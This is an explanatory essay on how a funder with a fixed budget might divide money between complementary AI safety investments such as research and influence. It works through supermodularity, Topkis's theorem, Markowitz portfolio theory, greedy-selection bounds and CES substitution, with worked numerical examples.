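# Supermodular payoffs and the allocation of money across complementary AI safety investments

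## Dividing a safety budget, and what mean-variance advice assumes

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Charitable foundations and private donors pay for much of the work, and each must divide a limited sum among very different projects. A common piece of advice from finance is to spread the money, because some of the bets will fail. In its financial form, that advice assumes the projects are separate bets whose results add up.

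Many safety projects depend on each other. A technique for making AI systems safe does little good if no developer uses it, and a developer who is willing to act needs a technique that works. Economists call two investments complements when each is worth more the more there is of the other. A payoff function turns amounts of the inputs into a result, and it is supermodular when every pair of inputs are complements or do not interact.

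### Research and influence

A funder with a fixed budget, say $100 million, could divide it between research and influence. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses these two categories to model a philanthropist trying to maximise the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work) arrives without catastrophe. In the paper, research means the ability to make AGI go well given complete control over the system. It includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models ready to deploy. Influence is the degree of control over how AGI is developed, whether through personal connections or policy. The definition of research assumes total influence, which suggests that the two are complements.

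Cook and Corlouer describe each input by a single number, its stock, which is how much of it the field already has. The funder's spending adds to that stock. The probability of success rises with both stocks, and the model's user sets how easily one can substitute for the other.

The split matches a current dispute among donors. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* (2025), reviewed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities. The executive summary states that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and AI companies adopt what the researchers recommend. It also puts funding for implementation at less than 10% of funding for research. That figure rests on what the summary calls quick estimates, and Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to measure the two amounts, though his sense is that research gets much more. A 2026 post, *The current bottleneck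 is political will, not research*, compares numbers of people instead. It reports about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance and concludes that an extra unit of effort now does more good through advocacy. Its author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

Even if both figures are about right, they describe only stocks and flows of money and people. A funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve on each side. A ratio of ten to one could be a serious misallocation or exactly right, depending on the payoff function.

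### Marginal value, complements and substitutes

The marginal value of an input is the gain from adding one more unit of it with everything else fixed. An input has diminishing returns when its marginal value falls as you add more of that input. For example, the first researchers on a problem pick the easy parts, so the hundredth has to look harder for something useful to do.

Dickens uses a convenient version of this when he compares AI safety as a whole with the much smaller effort to make AI go well for animals. He suggests that cost-effectiveness "maybe" scales with the inverse of the amount invested. On that assumption, a field with ten times the money gets a tenth as much from its next dollar, and the total payoff grows with the logarithm of spending. Returns need not diminish at every stage. Cook and Corlouer assume that each further dollar spent in a given year buys less, but they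 also let the price of research rise or fall as the stock of research grows. More research may open up parallel tracks and make further progress cheaper, or newcomers may need longer and longer to catch up.

An input has diminishing returns when its marginal value falls as its own quantity grows. Whether two inputs are complements or substitutes depends on how more of one changes the marginal value of the other. They are substitutes if it lowers that value. The table below compares three funders, each weighing one research project and one influence project. The figures are invented and show gains in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, in percentage points.

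| How the projects interact | Research alone | Influence alone | Both | What research adds once influence is in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Complements | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Substitutes | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

An evaluator who scores each project separately and adds the scores gets the right total when the projects do not interact. If two projects are complements, the total is too low. The evaluator might expect 2 points from a pair that would deliver 8, and may well reject both. If the projects are substitutes, the total is too high, and the evaluator might expect 8 points but get 5.

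Safety investments can also be substitutes. AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, and *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) argues that outside work of the same kind therefore usually changes the overall level of safety very little. If that is right, a funder's dollar and a company's dollar are largely substitutes, at least for safety work that helps sell products.

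Diminishing returns and complementarity are easy to confuse because both can make a neglected input look attractive, but they have different effects when another donor adds money. Suppose another donor puts $100 million into research. If research has diminishing returns and does not interact with influence, the next research dollar loses value and the next influence dollar is worth the same as before. If the two are complements, the next influence dollar becomes worth more, because there is more research for developers to apply. If they are substitutes, it becomes worth less. Someone who complains that influence is neglected may therefore mean that so little has been spent on it that its own easy wins remain, or that a pile of unused research has raised the value of getting developers to use it. Either claim can justify moving some of a fixed budget from research to influence after the other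 donor's money arrives. If only the first is true, the move is justified because the next research dollar has lost value. If the second is true, the next influence dollar has itself gained value.

### Markowitz's rule

An early use of the portfolio metaphor in AI safety is Krakovna (2017), *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, which argued that research teams should work from different assumptions, for instance about how closely future AI systems will resemble present ones, so that at least some of them turn out to be right. On this view, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical work was worth having, though controversial, because no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions. Krakovna ends by warning against putting all our eggs in one basket, but the argument neither uses variances nor needs them. It depends on the chance that at least one team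 is right, and once one team has the answer, a second team with another answer adds less. Even in this early argument, then, the research directions are substitutes, and the total payoff is not the sum of their separate payoffs.

The financial argument is different, and it goes back to Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*. An investor divides a sum among securities. Write Xᵢ for the share of the money in security i and Rᵢ for its return per dollar, which is uncertain. The return on the whole portfolio is

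R = X₁R₁ + X₂R₂ + … + XₙRₙ.

The expected return E is then the same weighted sum with each Rᵢ replaced by its mean, μᵢ. The variance V, the average squared distance of the return from its mean, is the sum of XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ over all pairs. Here σᵢⱼ is the covariance of two returns, which measures how much they move together. Because V depends on these covariances, the number of holdings is a poor guide to a portfolio's risk. Markowitz remarks that sixty railway securities diversify a portfolio less well than sixty spread across railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing.

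Markowitz calls a portfolio efficient if no other portfolio offers at least the same expected return (E) with less variance (V), or more E with no more V. He leaves the investor to choose from the efficient set. The usual way to choose, and the common form of the mean-variance rule, is to maximise E − λV, where λ (lambda) is the penalty the investor puts on each unit of variance.

Apply it to the $100 million. Suppose that a dollar of research and a dollar of influence have the same expected return, that the return on research has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2 and the return on influence a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are uncorrelated. If x is the share that goes to research, the covariance term drops out and

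V = 4x² + (1 − x)².

Putting everything into research gives a variance of 4, an even split gives 1.25, and putting everything into influence gives 1. The variance is lowest where its slope, 8x − 2(1 − x), is zero, at x = 0.2. A funder who only wants to minimise variance therefore puts $20 million into research and $80 million into influence, for a variance of 0.8. This is lower than the variance of influence alone, even though research is riskier, because independent errors partly cancel. The shares are inversely proportional to the variances, so influence, with a quarter of the variance, gets four times the money.

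With equal means, every funder who dislikes variance at all chooses this same split, because x doesn't affect E. If the expected return on research rises by 1, the best share for research becomes 0.2 + 1/(10λ). That share is 30% at λ = 1 and 60% at λ = 0.25. It reaches 100% at λ = 0.125 and stays there for any weaker dislike of risk, so the funder's only reason to hold both options is the penalty on variance.

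### What the rule assumes

That result follows from two assumptions in the formula for R. First, the total is a weighted sum of separate returns, so what happens to the research money doesn't affect what the influence money earns. Second, each return per dollar stays constant however many dollars are invested. Markowitz acknowledges this in a footnote to his discussion of an investor who looks only at expected return, where he writes that the results require anticipated returns to be "independent of the particular investor's portfolio".

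For somebody buying listed shares, this is close to true. A modest purchase does not change a railway's profits, and owning the railway does not raise a steel company's dividends. In the running example, the sum rules out complements and substitutes, and the constant return rules out diminishing returns. Covariances do not account for this interaction, because they appear in V but not in E. They measure whether two results tend to be good or bad together, whereas complementarity concerns whether spending on one changes the value of spending on the other.

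Without the penalty on variance, the funder maximises E alone. E is a weighted average of the inputs' means, so it is largest when all the weight is on the highest mean. A risk-neutral funder, who cares only about the expected result, therefore puts the whole $100 million into the input with the higher mean. If the means are equal, every division is equally good. Markowitz rejected the rule that investors should maximise expected return because it never favours diversification, which he wrote "is both observed and sensible".

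Several writers on philanthropy accept the conclusion he found absurd. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* points out that investors diversify to protect themselves, while donors care about the people they are helping. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, makes the philosophical case, arguing against recent work in decision theory that allows for risk aversion. Snowden holds that choices affecting other people's welfare should maximise its expected value. This argument fits the running example well, because the result there is itself a probability of avoiding catastrophe. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, discusses mean and variance as an easily computed approximation to expected utility, but a funder who wants to avoid catastrophe can maximise that probability directly.

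Some of the support for giving to one charity does not even need the payoff to be a sum. *The one charity theorem*, an undated and avowedly informal note, assumes only that the payoff is a smooth function of the donations and that the budget is small. Any smooth function looks like a straight line over a short enough distance, so the payoff is approximately its present value plus each donation multiplied by the marginal value of its recipient. The donor does best by giving everything to the recipient with the highest marginal value, and exact ties are vanishingly unlikely. Uncertainty about which recipient that is does not help the case for splitting, because the donor can fold the uncertainty into the expected payoff and back the best guess. Interactions between the donor's own gifts vanish too. Their effect goes with the product of the two gifts, so halving both halves the direct benefit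 and quarters the part due to interaction. (The stocks already in place still matter, because they help to fix which marginal value is higher.)

The theorem fails when the donor can foresee a jump in the payoff, as when two charities each need a small sum to reach a goal. It also fails when the budget is large relative to what it buys, which is the main concern for AI safety. Snowden finds that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply much more to large grant-making institutions than to typical individual donors. The simplest of these reasons, given in the EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification*, is that a very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, runs into diminishing returns until that charity is no longer the best place for the next dollar. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model controls all of its community's money for reducing AI risk, $4 billion in the default setting,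 and a funder spending on that scale can't treat marginal values as fixed.

A large, risk-neutral funder can have good reason to divide its budget, regardless of variance, if returns are not constant. Donors already routinely allow for this. The assumption that the total payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each input gets less attention, even from writers who insist that research is useless until someone applies it. The remaining question is whether, when the expected payoff includes an interaction between the inputs, the funder should spread the $100 million over research and influence, pay for whichever is scarcer, or do neither.

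## What supermodularity means and what it proves

Economists have a general theory of payoffs whose inputs reinforce each other. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used it to explain why firms often change many practices at once, and why a practice that works well in one firm can fail in another. The theory's central theorem gives conditions under which a change that favours more of one input also raises the best amounts of the others.

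### From a table to an inequality

Take again the funder whose two projects are complements, and set out the gains, in percentage points, in a two-by-two table.

| | Without the influence project | With the influence project |
|---|---|---|
| Without the research project | 0 | 1 |
| With the research project | 1 | 8 |

The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 6 points. Those points come from the combination, so crediting them to either project alone would be arbitrary.

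The columns show the same fact, since research adds 1 point in the left-hand column and 7 in the right-hand one. Economists call this property increasing differences, because the difference research makes increases once influence is in place. Across the rows, influence also adds 1 and 7. Complementarity is therefore always mutual, meaning that each investment raises the value of the other by the same amount.

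A funder usually chooses amounts as well as projects, so the definition has to cover any two spending plans. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, state it with two operations called join and meet. Suppose plan x puts $60 million into research and $40 million into influence, while plan y puts in $30 million and $70 million. Their join, written x ∨ y, takes the larger amount of each input, which gives $60 million and $70 million. Their meet, x ∧ y, takes the smaller amounts, $30 million and $40 million. A payoff function f is supermodular if, for every pair of plans,

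f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y).

If x is research alone and y is influence alone in the table, their join is both projects and their meet is neither, so the inequality is 8 + 0 ≥ 1 + 1. An example of a payoff that depends on amounts is f = R × I, where R and I are the millions spent on research and influence and the units of the payoff are arbitrary. The two plans are worth 2,400 and 2,100, their join is worth 4,200, and their meet is worth 1,200. The inequality is then 4,200 + 1,200 ≥ 2,400 + 2,100, or 5,400 ≥ 4,500.

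If one plan has at least as much of everything as the other, the join is the bigger plan, the meet is the smaller one, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. A function of one input is therefore always supermodular, whatever its shape, because supermodularity restricts only how inputs interact.

There is a quicker test for smooth payoffs, which are supermodular exactly when their cross-partials, such as ∂²f/∂R∂I, are nowhere negative. The gap between the two sides of the inequality equals the integral of the cross-partial over the rectangle whose corners are the four plans. In the example, the cross-partial of R × I is 1 everywhere and the rectangle measures 30 by 30, so the gap is 900. With more than two inputs, it is enough to check each pair while holding the rest fixed, as Milgrom and Roberts point out, so ten inputs need 45 checks.

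Whether two projects are complements depends on the scale used to measure the payoff. If f = R × I, then log f = log R + log I, which has no interaction term. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude and someone who thinks in percentage points could therefore disagree about whether the same two projects are complements. For a funder who wants to maximise the probability of avoiding catastrophe, the relevant scale is that probability.

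"Research" covers many activities, and some of them are substitutes, such as two teams working on the same problem. Milgrom and Roberts show that the payoff can still be supermodular in research and influence. Suppose the total payoff is f(R, I) + g(R, a), where f is supermodular and a describes how the funder divides the research money among teams. If the funder picks the best a for each R, the maximized value of g depends only on R. A function of one input is always supermodular, so the whole payoff is too. This argument requires that the division of money interact only with the amount of research. That condition fails if, say, one team's results are unusually easy for developers to adopt, because the choice of team then interacts with influence as well.

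### Topkis's theorem

Milgrom and Roberts trace the theory of maximising supermodular functions to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s. Topkis published the first results in 1978, and the main one is named after him.

Suppose for now that the funder has no fixed budget and can spend as much or as little as seems worthwhile. Let θ (theta) stand for some circumstance outside the funder's control, such as how cheap research is. The theorem has three conditions:

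- The payoff is supermodular in the funder's choices.
- A higher θ raises the marginal value of each choice, or at least does not lower it.
- Whenever two plans are available, their join and their meet are available too. Mathematicians call such a set of plans a sublattice.

When θ rises, the best plan then does not fall in any component. (If several plans tie for best, this holds for the largest of them and for the smallest.)

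The cost of each project in the table can be measured by the percentage points that the same money would gain elsewhere. If influence costs 3 and research costs 6, funding both gives a net gain of 8 − 9 = −1. Influence alone gives −2 and research alone gives −5, so the funder does best to pay for neither. If the cost of research falls to 4, funding both gives 8 − 7 = 1, and the funder pays for both. Influence still costs 3 and would still lose 2 points on its own, but the funder now wants it because research has become cheaper.

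If the funder had held influence at zero, the cheaper research would still have lost 3 points and nothing would have changed. Letting the other choice adjust makes the response bigger, and this is a general feature of complements. A smooth example shows by how much. Take the payoff

θR + bRI − R²/2 − I²/2,

where b, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the interaction. With influence held fixed, one more unit of θ raises the best R by 1. But more research makes it worth having b more units of influence, which in turn justifies b² more research, and so on. The total rise in R is 1 + b² + b⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − b²). That is 1.33 for b = 0.5 and 5.26 for b = 0.9. An analyst who estimates the response of one input while treating the others as fixed will therefore underestimate it, and badly so if the complementarity is strong.

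To prove this, let x be a best plan at the old θ and x′ a best plan at the new, higher one. Since x is best at the old θ, moving up to it from the meet of x and x′ does not lower the payoff there. By supermodularity, the same increases add at least as much to the payoff when they start from x′, where they lead to the join of x and x′. The higher θ can only add to that gain. So moving from x′ to the join does not lower the payoff at the new θ. Since x′ is a best plan there, the join is too, and it has at least as much of every input as x.

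The argument compares the payoffs of four plans and uses no derivatives. Economists usually set the derivatives of the payoff to zero and work out how the solution shifts when θ changes. This requires the payoff to be smooth and also concave, which roughly means that returns diminish in every direction. Without concavity, a plan with zero derivatives might not be the best one. The method also usually assumes a convex set of plans, in which any average of two available plans is also available. A funder deciding whether to found an institute often has no such set, because it cannot found half an institute.

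Complementarity can by itself make a payoff function non-concave. Under f = R × I, each input has constant returns when the other is fixed, but doubling both quadruples the payoff. Milgrom and Roberts note that strong complementarities among enough choices always have this effect. Standard methods that rely on concavity are therefore least reliable where the interaction matters most.

### The modern factory

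In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) applied the theory to the shift then under way from mass production to flexible manufacturing. The flexible firms made many products, stressed quality, responded quickly to the market and used advanced equipment. The paper's model, in which a firm chooses its policies to maximise profit, reproduces many of the patterns observed in these firms.

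Their later essay lists the parts of the modern strategy, including flexible machines and workers, frequent product improvements, broad product lines, rising quality, falling costs and prices, and low inventories. Some of these are reductions, but they still fit the theory. The theory requires each choice to have an order, and the analyst can let "more" mean a lower price or a smaller stock of unsold goods.

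Arithmetic shows how such choices become complements. If a factory switches its machines between products m times a year, at a cost of s each time, it spends m × s a year on switching. Cutting s by a dollar saves m dollars, so cheaper switching is worth most to a factory that switches often. In turn, a factory that can switch cheaply loses less by making short runs and keeping small stocks. Cutting the cost of each unit by a dollar likewise saves a dollar for every unit sold, so it is worth more when a lower price raises sales.

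If programmable machines become cheaper while other prices stay the same, the firm buys more of them, which makes switching between products cheaper. Short production runs then make sense, so the firm needs smaller inventories and can offer a wider range of products. It can also redesign a product without first selling a large stock of the old version. Frequent redesigns and a wide range make programmable machines more valuable, so the firm buys still more of them. The initial fall in the price of the machines causes all of these changes.

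The prediction gives only the direction of change, and it holds only if the choices are complements. Firms might also adopt the same practices together because they copy each other or because good managers like all of them, and telling these explanations apart takes statistical work.

### Fit, and the case of Lincoln Electric

If practices are complements, there may be more than one sensible way to run a firm. Milgrom and Roberts (1995), in *Complementarities and fit strategy, structure, and organizational change in manufacturing*, applied this idea of fit to Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment.

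Lincoln was famous for paying its factory workers by the piece. It also paid large yearly bonuses that depended on each worker's merit rating, guaranteed employment to established staff, and promoted from within. These policies support one another. Piece rates reward speed, but workers hold back if they suspect that working faster will put some of them out of a job, and the employment guarantee removes that fear. Piece rates also tempt workers to neglect work that isn't counted, such as helping a colleague, and a bonus based on a supervisor's rating can correct for this. A rival that copied only the piece rates would have this problem without the bonus to correct it. Even Lincoln could not repeat its original plant's success at the sites it later bought or built, or in its foreign operations.

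*Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, attributes the decline of piece rates in manufacturing to the spread of modern methods. Under these methods, the same workers do some tasks that are easy to observe and others that are hard to observe, and a piece rate pays only for what someone can count. So whether piece rates are a good policy depends on what the rest of the firm is like.

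Milgrom and Roberts find the same kind of system in large Japanese companies of the post-war decades. Those companies promised their permanent employees a secure job and hired almost entirely at entry level, straight from school or university. If no major firm hires people in mid-career, someone who loses a job will probably never find a comparable one. The hiring policy therefore makes the promise of a secure job more valuable to workers, and few would accept the policy without that promise. Companies elsewhere that copied single elements of the Japanese system often failed, while some that adopted many elements at about the same time did well.

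This is suggestive evidence at best. The essay on Japan is interpretive by its own description and contains no formal model of the Japanese economy, and Lincoln is a single company. But the logical point doesn't depend on either case. When choices are complements, a firm can reach a position where no single change helps but a coordinated change would help a great deal. Its performance may even have to get worse before it improves, because a half-finished reform breaks the old fit among its choices before creating a new one. Milgrom and Roberts add that reformers who see these early losses may abandon a sound plan.

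### Choosing one project at a time

A funder who judges applications one by one can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the funder has enough money for two of three applicants. A is a safety technique that no developer will adopt without help. B is a team that is good at getting developers to adopt techniques but has none worth adopting. A and B are each worth 0 alone, but together they are worth 10. C is worth 1 whether or not A or B is funded.

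A funder who always picks the best next project begins with C, because C alone gives 1 and A or B alone gives 0. In the second round, neither A nor B would add anything without the other. The funder ends with a payoff of 1, although the best pair, A and B, gives 10. Each step was the best one available at the time, and every estimate was correct.

Reviewing the grants afterwards might help. If the funder had given the second grant to A anyway, a later review could replace C with B and raise the payoff from 1 to 10. But if there were a fourth applicant, D, also worth 1 alone, the funder would pick C and D for a total of 2. Replacing just one of them with A or B would lower the total to 1, so the review would have to replace both at once to find the better pair.

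Separate donors can also end up funding neither investment, even when both would gain from funding both. Suppose one donor decides whether to fund A and another whether to fund B, and each values the joint result plus 1 for keeping the money. If neither gives, each gets 1. A donor who gives alone gets 0, so neither wants to give first. If both give, each gets 10, and neither wants to withdraw. Milgrom and Roberts describe a class of games like this, in which each player's marginal gain from doing more rises with what the others do. If every player also benefits when the others do more, the equilibrium with the most activity is best for everyone. Players who don't talk to each other may not reach it.

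The greedy algorithm always picks the best next item, and it works rather well for substitutes. If a payoff is submodular, starts at zero, and is monotone (adding a project never reduces it), the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff for the same number of projects. *Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) calls this guarantee classic. The proof of the guarantee shows where the argument fails for complements.

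Let K be the number of places, and let the gap be the difference between the best possible payoff and the payoff so far. Adding all K projects of the best set to the current selection would close the gap. If the projects are substitutes, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them alone closes at least 1/K of the gap. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after K rounds the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the best payoff. This bound is a quarter when K = 2 and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as K grows.

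With complements, the separate gains can add up to less than the joint gain. In the example, A and B together would add 10 to an empty selection, but each adds 0 on its own, so the greedy rule gives no reason to pick either. If the joint gain were a million instead of 10, the greedy funder would still end with 1. The greedy rule therefore cannot guarantee any fixed percentage of the best payoff for supermodular payoffs in general.

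No cleverer rule is known to be both fast and reliable on every large problem of this kind. Bai and Bilmes study payoffs that are the sum of a submodular and a supermodular part. They show that, without further assumptions, even guaranteeing some fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard. A funder with three applicants can check all three pairs, but a funder with 100 applicants and money for ten has about 17 trillion possible selections.

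Guarantees return if the complementarity is limited. Bai and Bilmes prove that, when the payoff is purely supermodular, the greedy choice achieves at least a certain fraction of the best payoff. That fraction is the lowest ratio, across all projects, of what a project adds alone to what it adds once all the others are in place. (They call one minus this ratio the supermodular curvature.) A and B each add 0 alone and 10 once the other is in place, so the guarantee is zero. If each were worth 4 alone and they were still worth 10 together, each would add 6 once the other was in place, and the guarantee would be two-thirds. The projects in the table at the start, with values of 1, 1 and 8, give one-seventh. When some projects also duplicate each other, the guarantee shrinks further. In the worst case for duplication, where some project's submodular part adds nothing once the rest are in place,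 a ratio of one half guarantees only about 39% of the best payoff.

These are lower bounds, and a greedy funder will often do better. The ratio is still useful to ask about, because if most applicants can achieve a good share of their potential alone, judging them separately is a reasonable shortcut. The shortcut is risky when some projects look worthless alone but would be very valuable alongside others.

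Funding projects one at a time goes wrong when both halves of a pair are missing. If a team like B is already at work, A is worth 10 from the start, and the funder picks it first. Likewise, if there is already a large stock of research that developers could apply but don't, a careful evaluator would see the value of influence without considering any pairs. The pairs most likely to be overlooked consist of a new technique and the new kind of institution needed to put it into practice.

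Checking every combination is rarely feasible, since 100 applicants make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that firms that can't examine everything look for new activities that complement one they have just increased. A funder could similarly ask each applicant what else would have to exist for the project to succeed, and look for someone to supply it. This is much less work than scoring thousands of pairs, though it relies on applicants knowing what they lack.

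### Plans that a fixed budget rules out

Topkis's theorem requires that the join of any two available plans is also available. The two plans at the beginning of this section split $100 million into $60 million and $40 million, and into $30 million and $70 million. Their join, $60 million and $70 million, costs $130 million. A funder with only $100 million cannot choose it, so the proof fails at the step that moves to the join. Milgrom and Roberts describe such constraints as forcing a choice between a high value of one input and a high value of the other.

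When research becomes more promising, a funder with no fixed budget should want at least as much of both inputs as before. A funder who has already committed the whole $100 million can buy more research only by spending less on influence, even though the extra research makes influence more valuable. The sign of the cross-partial does not determine how to divide the money. R × I and R² + I² + RI both have a cross-partial of 1, but with 100 units to divide, an even split maximises R × I, while giving everything to one input maximises R² + I² + RI.

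## When a fixed budget should be spread over complements

R × I and R² + I² + RI lead to opposite divisions of the budget because an input's marginal value changes differently as the funder buys more of it. Under R × I, the hundredth unit of research is worth as much as the first. Under R² + I² + RI, each unit is worth more than the one before, which favors concentrating the budget on one input even though the interaction term favors spreading it.

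### A test along the budget line

If we measure research, x, and influence, y, in dollars, one dollar buys one unit of either. The possible divisions of a fixed budget then form a straight line, the budget line, and the funder moves along it by shifting a dollar from one input to the other. The marginal values of research and influence are f₁ and f₂, and the cross-partial is f₁₂. The rates at which the marginal values change with their own inputs are f₁₁ and f₂₂, which are negative when returns diminish.

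Moving a dollar from influence to research gains f₁ and loses f₂. Afterwards there is a dollar more of research and a dollar less of influence. The value of the next research dollar has changed by f₁₁ because of the extra research, and by −f₁₂ because of the missing influence. The value of the next influence dollar has changed by f₁₂ − f₂₂. So the net gain from moving another dollar has changed by

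f₁₁ − 2f₁₂ + f₂₂.

If the second derivative of the payoff along the budget line is negative throughout, each further dollar moved from one input to the other gains less than the one before, so the payoff is concave along the line and has a single peak. If it is positive throughout, each dollar moved gains more than the last, and the best plan puts the whole budget on one input. The cross-partial counts twice in this derivative because moving a dollar changes both inputs. It has a minus sign, so complementarity always favours spreading, but increasing returns to either input favour concentration and can outweigh it.

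With a payoff of x² + y² + kxy and a budget of 1, spending everything on one input gives 1 whatever k is, while an even split gives 0.75 if k = 1 and 1.25 if k = 3. Since f₁₁ and f₂₂ are both 2 and f₁₂ is k, the test expression f₁₁ + f₂₂ − 2f₁₂ equals 4 − 2k. It changes sign at k = 2, where every division of the budget gives exactly 1. For k between 0 and 2, the inputs are complements and the payoff is supermodular, but an even split is the worst way to divide the budget.

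Passing the test does not guarantee that a mixture is best, because a concave payoff can still peak at an end of the budget line, where one input gets all the money. The funder should pay for both research and influence only if moving a dollar to the unfunded input would raise the payoff, both when research has the whole budget and when influence does.

### A risk-neutral funder who diversifies

The linear portfolio in Markowitz's formula gave a risk-neutral funder no reason to hold two things. Let w be the share of the budget that goes to research, let m₁ and m₂ be the expected returns on research and influence, and add an interaction term:

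m₁w + m₂(1 − w) + k·w(1 − w).

The last term is zero when all the money goes to one input, and it is largest at an even split, where it adds k/4. Setting the slope, m₁ − m₂ + k(1 − 2w), to zero gives the best share:

w = 1/2 + (m₁ − m₂)/(2k).

If research has the higher mean, this share is below 100% only when k exceeds the gap between the means. The funder loses that gap by moving the first dollar out of research but gains k, because the dollar combines with a budget that is otherwise all research.

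With means of 10 and 8, the gap is 2. The best share for research is 100% at k = 2, 75% at k = 4 and 62.5% at k = 8, and it approaches 50% as k grows. This funder diversifies even with no penalty on variance, though the gain from diversifying can be small. The best division gives 10.25 at k = 4 and 11.125 at k = 8, compared with 10 for research alone.

The formula can give the worst split instead of the best if the inputs are substitutes. At k = −4 it gives a share of 25%, where the slope is zero because the payoff is at its lowest. That payoff is 7.75, less than either input would give alone.

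The size of k also depends on the size of the budget. The interaction comes from the product of two amounts of money, so doubling the budget doubles the direct return and quadruples the part due to the interaction. Per dollar, k doubles. If k is 4 for a budget of $100 million, it is 2 for a budget of $50 million and 8 for one of $200 million. The funder with $50 million should put all of it into research, the one with $100 million should give influence $25 million, and the one with $200 million should give it $75 million. A small foundation that copies the percentages of a large one can therefore get the answer wrong even if both hold the same views about research and influence. (This assumes that neither input has any existing stock, which would change the sums.)

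### How readily one input replaces the other

The interaction formula is simple, but a single number k is a crude way to describe how two inputs work together. Economists often use a family of functions that Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow explored in 1961. For research R and influence I, it is

f = (aR^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on research and ρ (rho) sets how easily the inputs replace each other. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, points out that every function in the family is a weighted mean. At ρ = 1 it is the ordinary average, near ρ = 0 it is the geometric mean, and at ρ = −1 it is the harmonic mean. With equal weights and inputs of 1 and 4, these means are 2.5, 2 and 1.6. As ρ falls without limit, the mean approaches the smaller input, which is 1, and the function approaches fixed proportions. A lower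 ρ therefore makes an imbalance between the inputs more costly.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ). If research becomes 1% more expensive relative to influence, a funder who wants the same result at the lowest cost will reduce the ratio of research to influence by about σ%. Economists call the function CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ is the same whatever amounts the funder starts from.

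The best division of a budget follows from the demand functions in Rutherford (2002), in *Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions*. If p_R and p_I are the prices of a unit of research and a unit of influence, then

spending on research ÷ spending on influence = (a/(1 − a))^σ × (p_R/p_I)^(1 − σ).

The table gives the share of the budget that goes to research when its weight is 0.6.

| ρ | σ | Research's share at equal prices | Research's share if research costs twice as much |
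|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.09 | 51% | 66% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 55% | 63% |
| near 0 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 88% | 32% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 0% |

When σ is low, the funder buys nearly equal amounts of research and influence, even though research has a weight of 0.6 and influence 0.4. When σ is high, the same weights lead the funder to spend nearly all the money on research. The effect of price also depends on σ. If research doubles in price when σ is low, the funder has to spend more on it to keep the two in balance, because influence can't replace it. When σ is high, the funder moves money from research to influence.

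When research and influence were perfect substitutes in Cook and Corlouer's model, nearly all the spending went to research, which was cheaper under the inputs they had chosen.

A funder will rarely know ρ, so it helps to know how much payoff a wrong guess would lose. At equal prices and with a budget of 1, an even split gives 0.5 whatever ρ is. The best split gives 0.501 at ρ = −10, 0.514 at ρ = 0.3, 0.545 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.6 at ρ = 1, so the even split never loses more than about 17% of the best payoff. Putting everything into research is best at ρ = 1 and loses only 3% at ρ = 0.8, but it loses 65% at ρ = 0.3 and everything at ρ = 0 or below. A funder with little idea of ρ could reasonably choose something near an even split, provided the weights are fairly close. If research had a weight of 0.9 and the inputs were perfect substitutes, the even split would lose 44%.

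Bergstrom notes that the curves of equal payoff have the usual convex shape only if ρ is at most 1. If ρ is above 1, they curve the other way, so the funder should concentrate the budget.

### Two meanings of "complement"

People who work with CES functions often call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. By that definition, research and influence are substitutes in the last three rows of the table, but by the definition used in supermodularity, they are complements in every row except the last.

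This follows from a formula that John Hicks gave in 1932 and that HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* derives step by step. With two inputs and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles the payoff,

f₁₂ = f₁f₂/(σf).

The right-hand side is positive for every finite, positive σ because, under constant returns, marginal values depend only on the ratio of the inputs. Doubling both inputs therefore leaves the marginal value of research unchanged. If doubling research alone lowers that value, doubling influence as well must raise it back to its original level.

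Suppose there is one unit of each input, and research again has a weight of 0.6. The payoff is then 1 and the marginal values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the cross-partial is 0.24/σ, which is 2.64 at ρ = −10, 0.24 near ρ = 0 and 0.048 at ρ = 0.8. Two advisers could describe the same function, with ρ = 0.8, and disagree about whether the funder should pay for both inputs because they are complements or put nearly all the money into the better one because they are substitutes. The best split for that function is 88% to research and 12% to influence.

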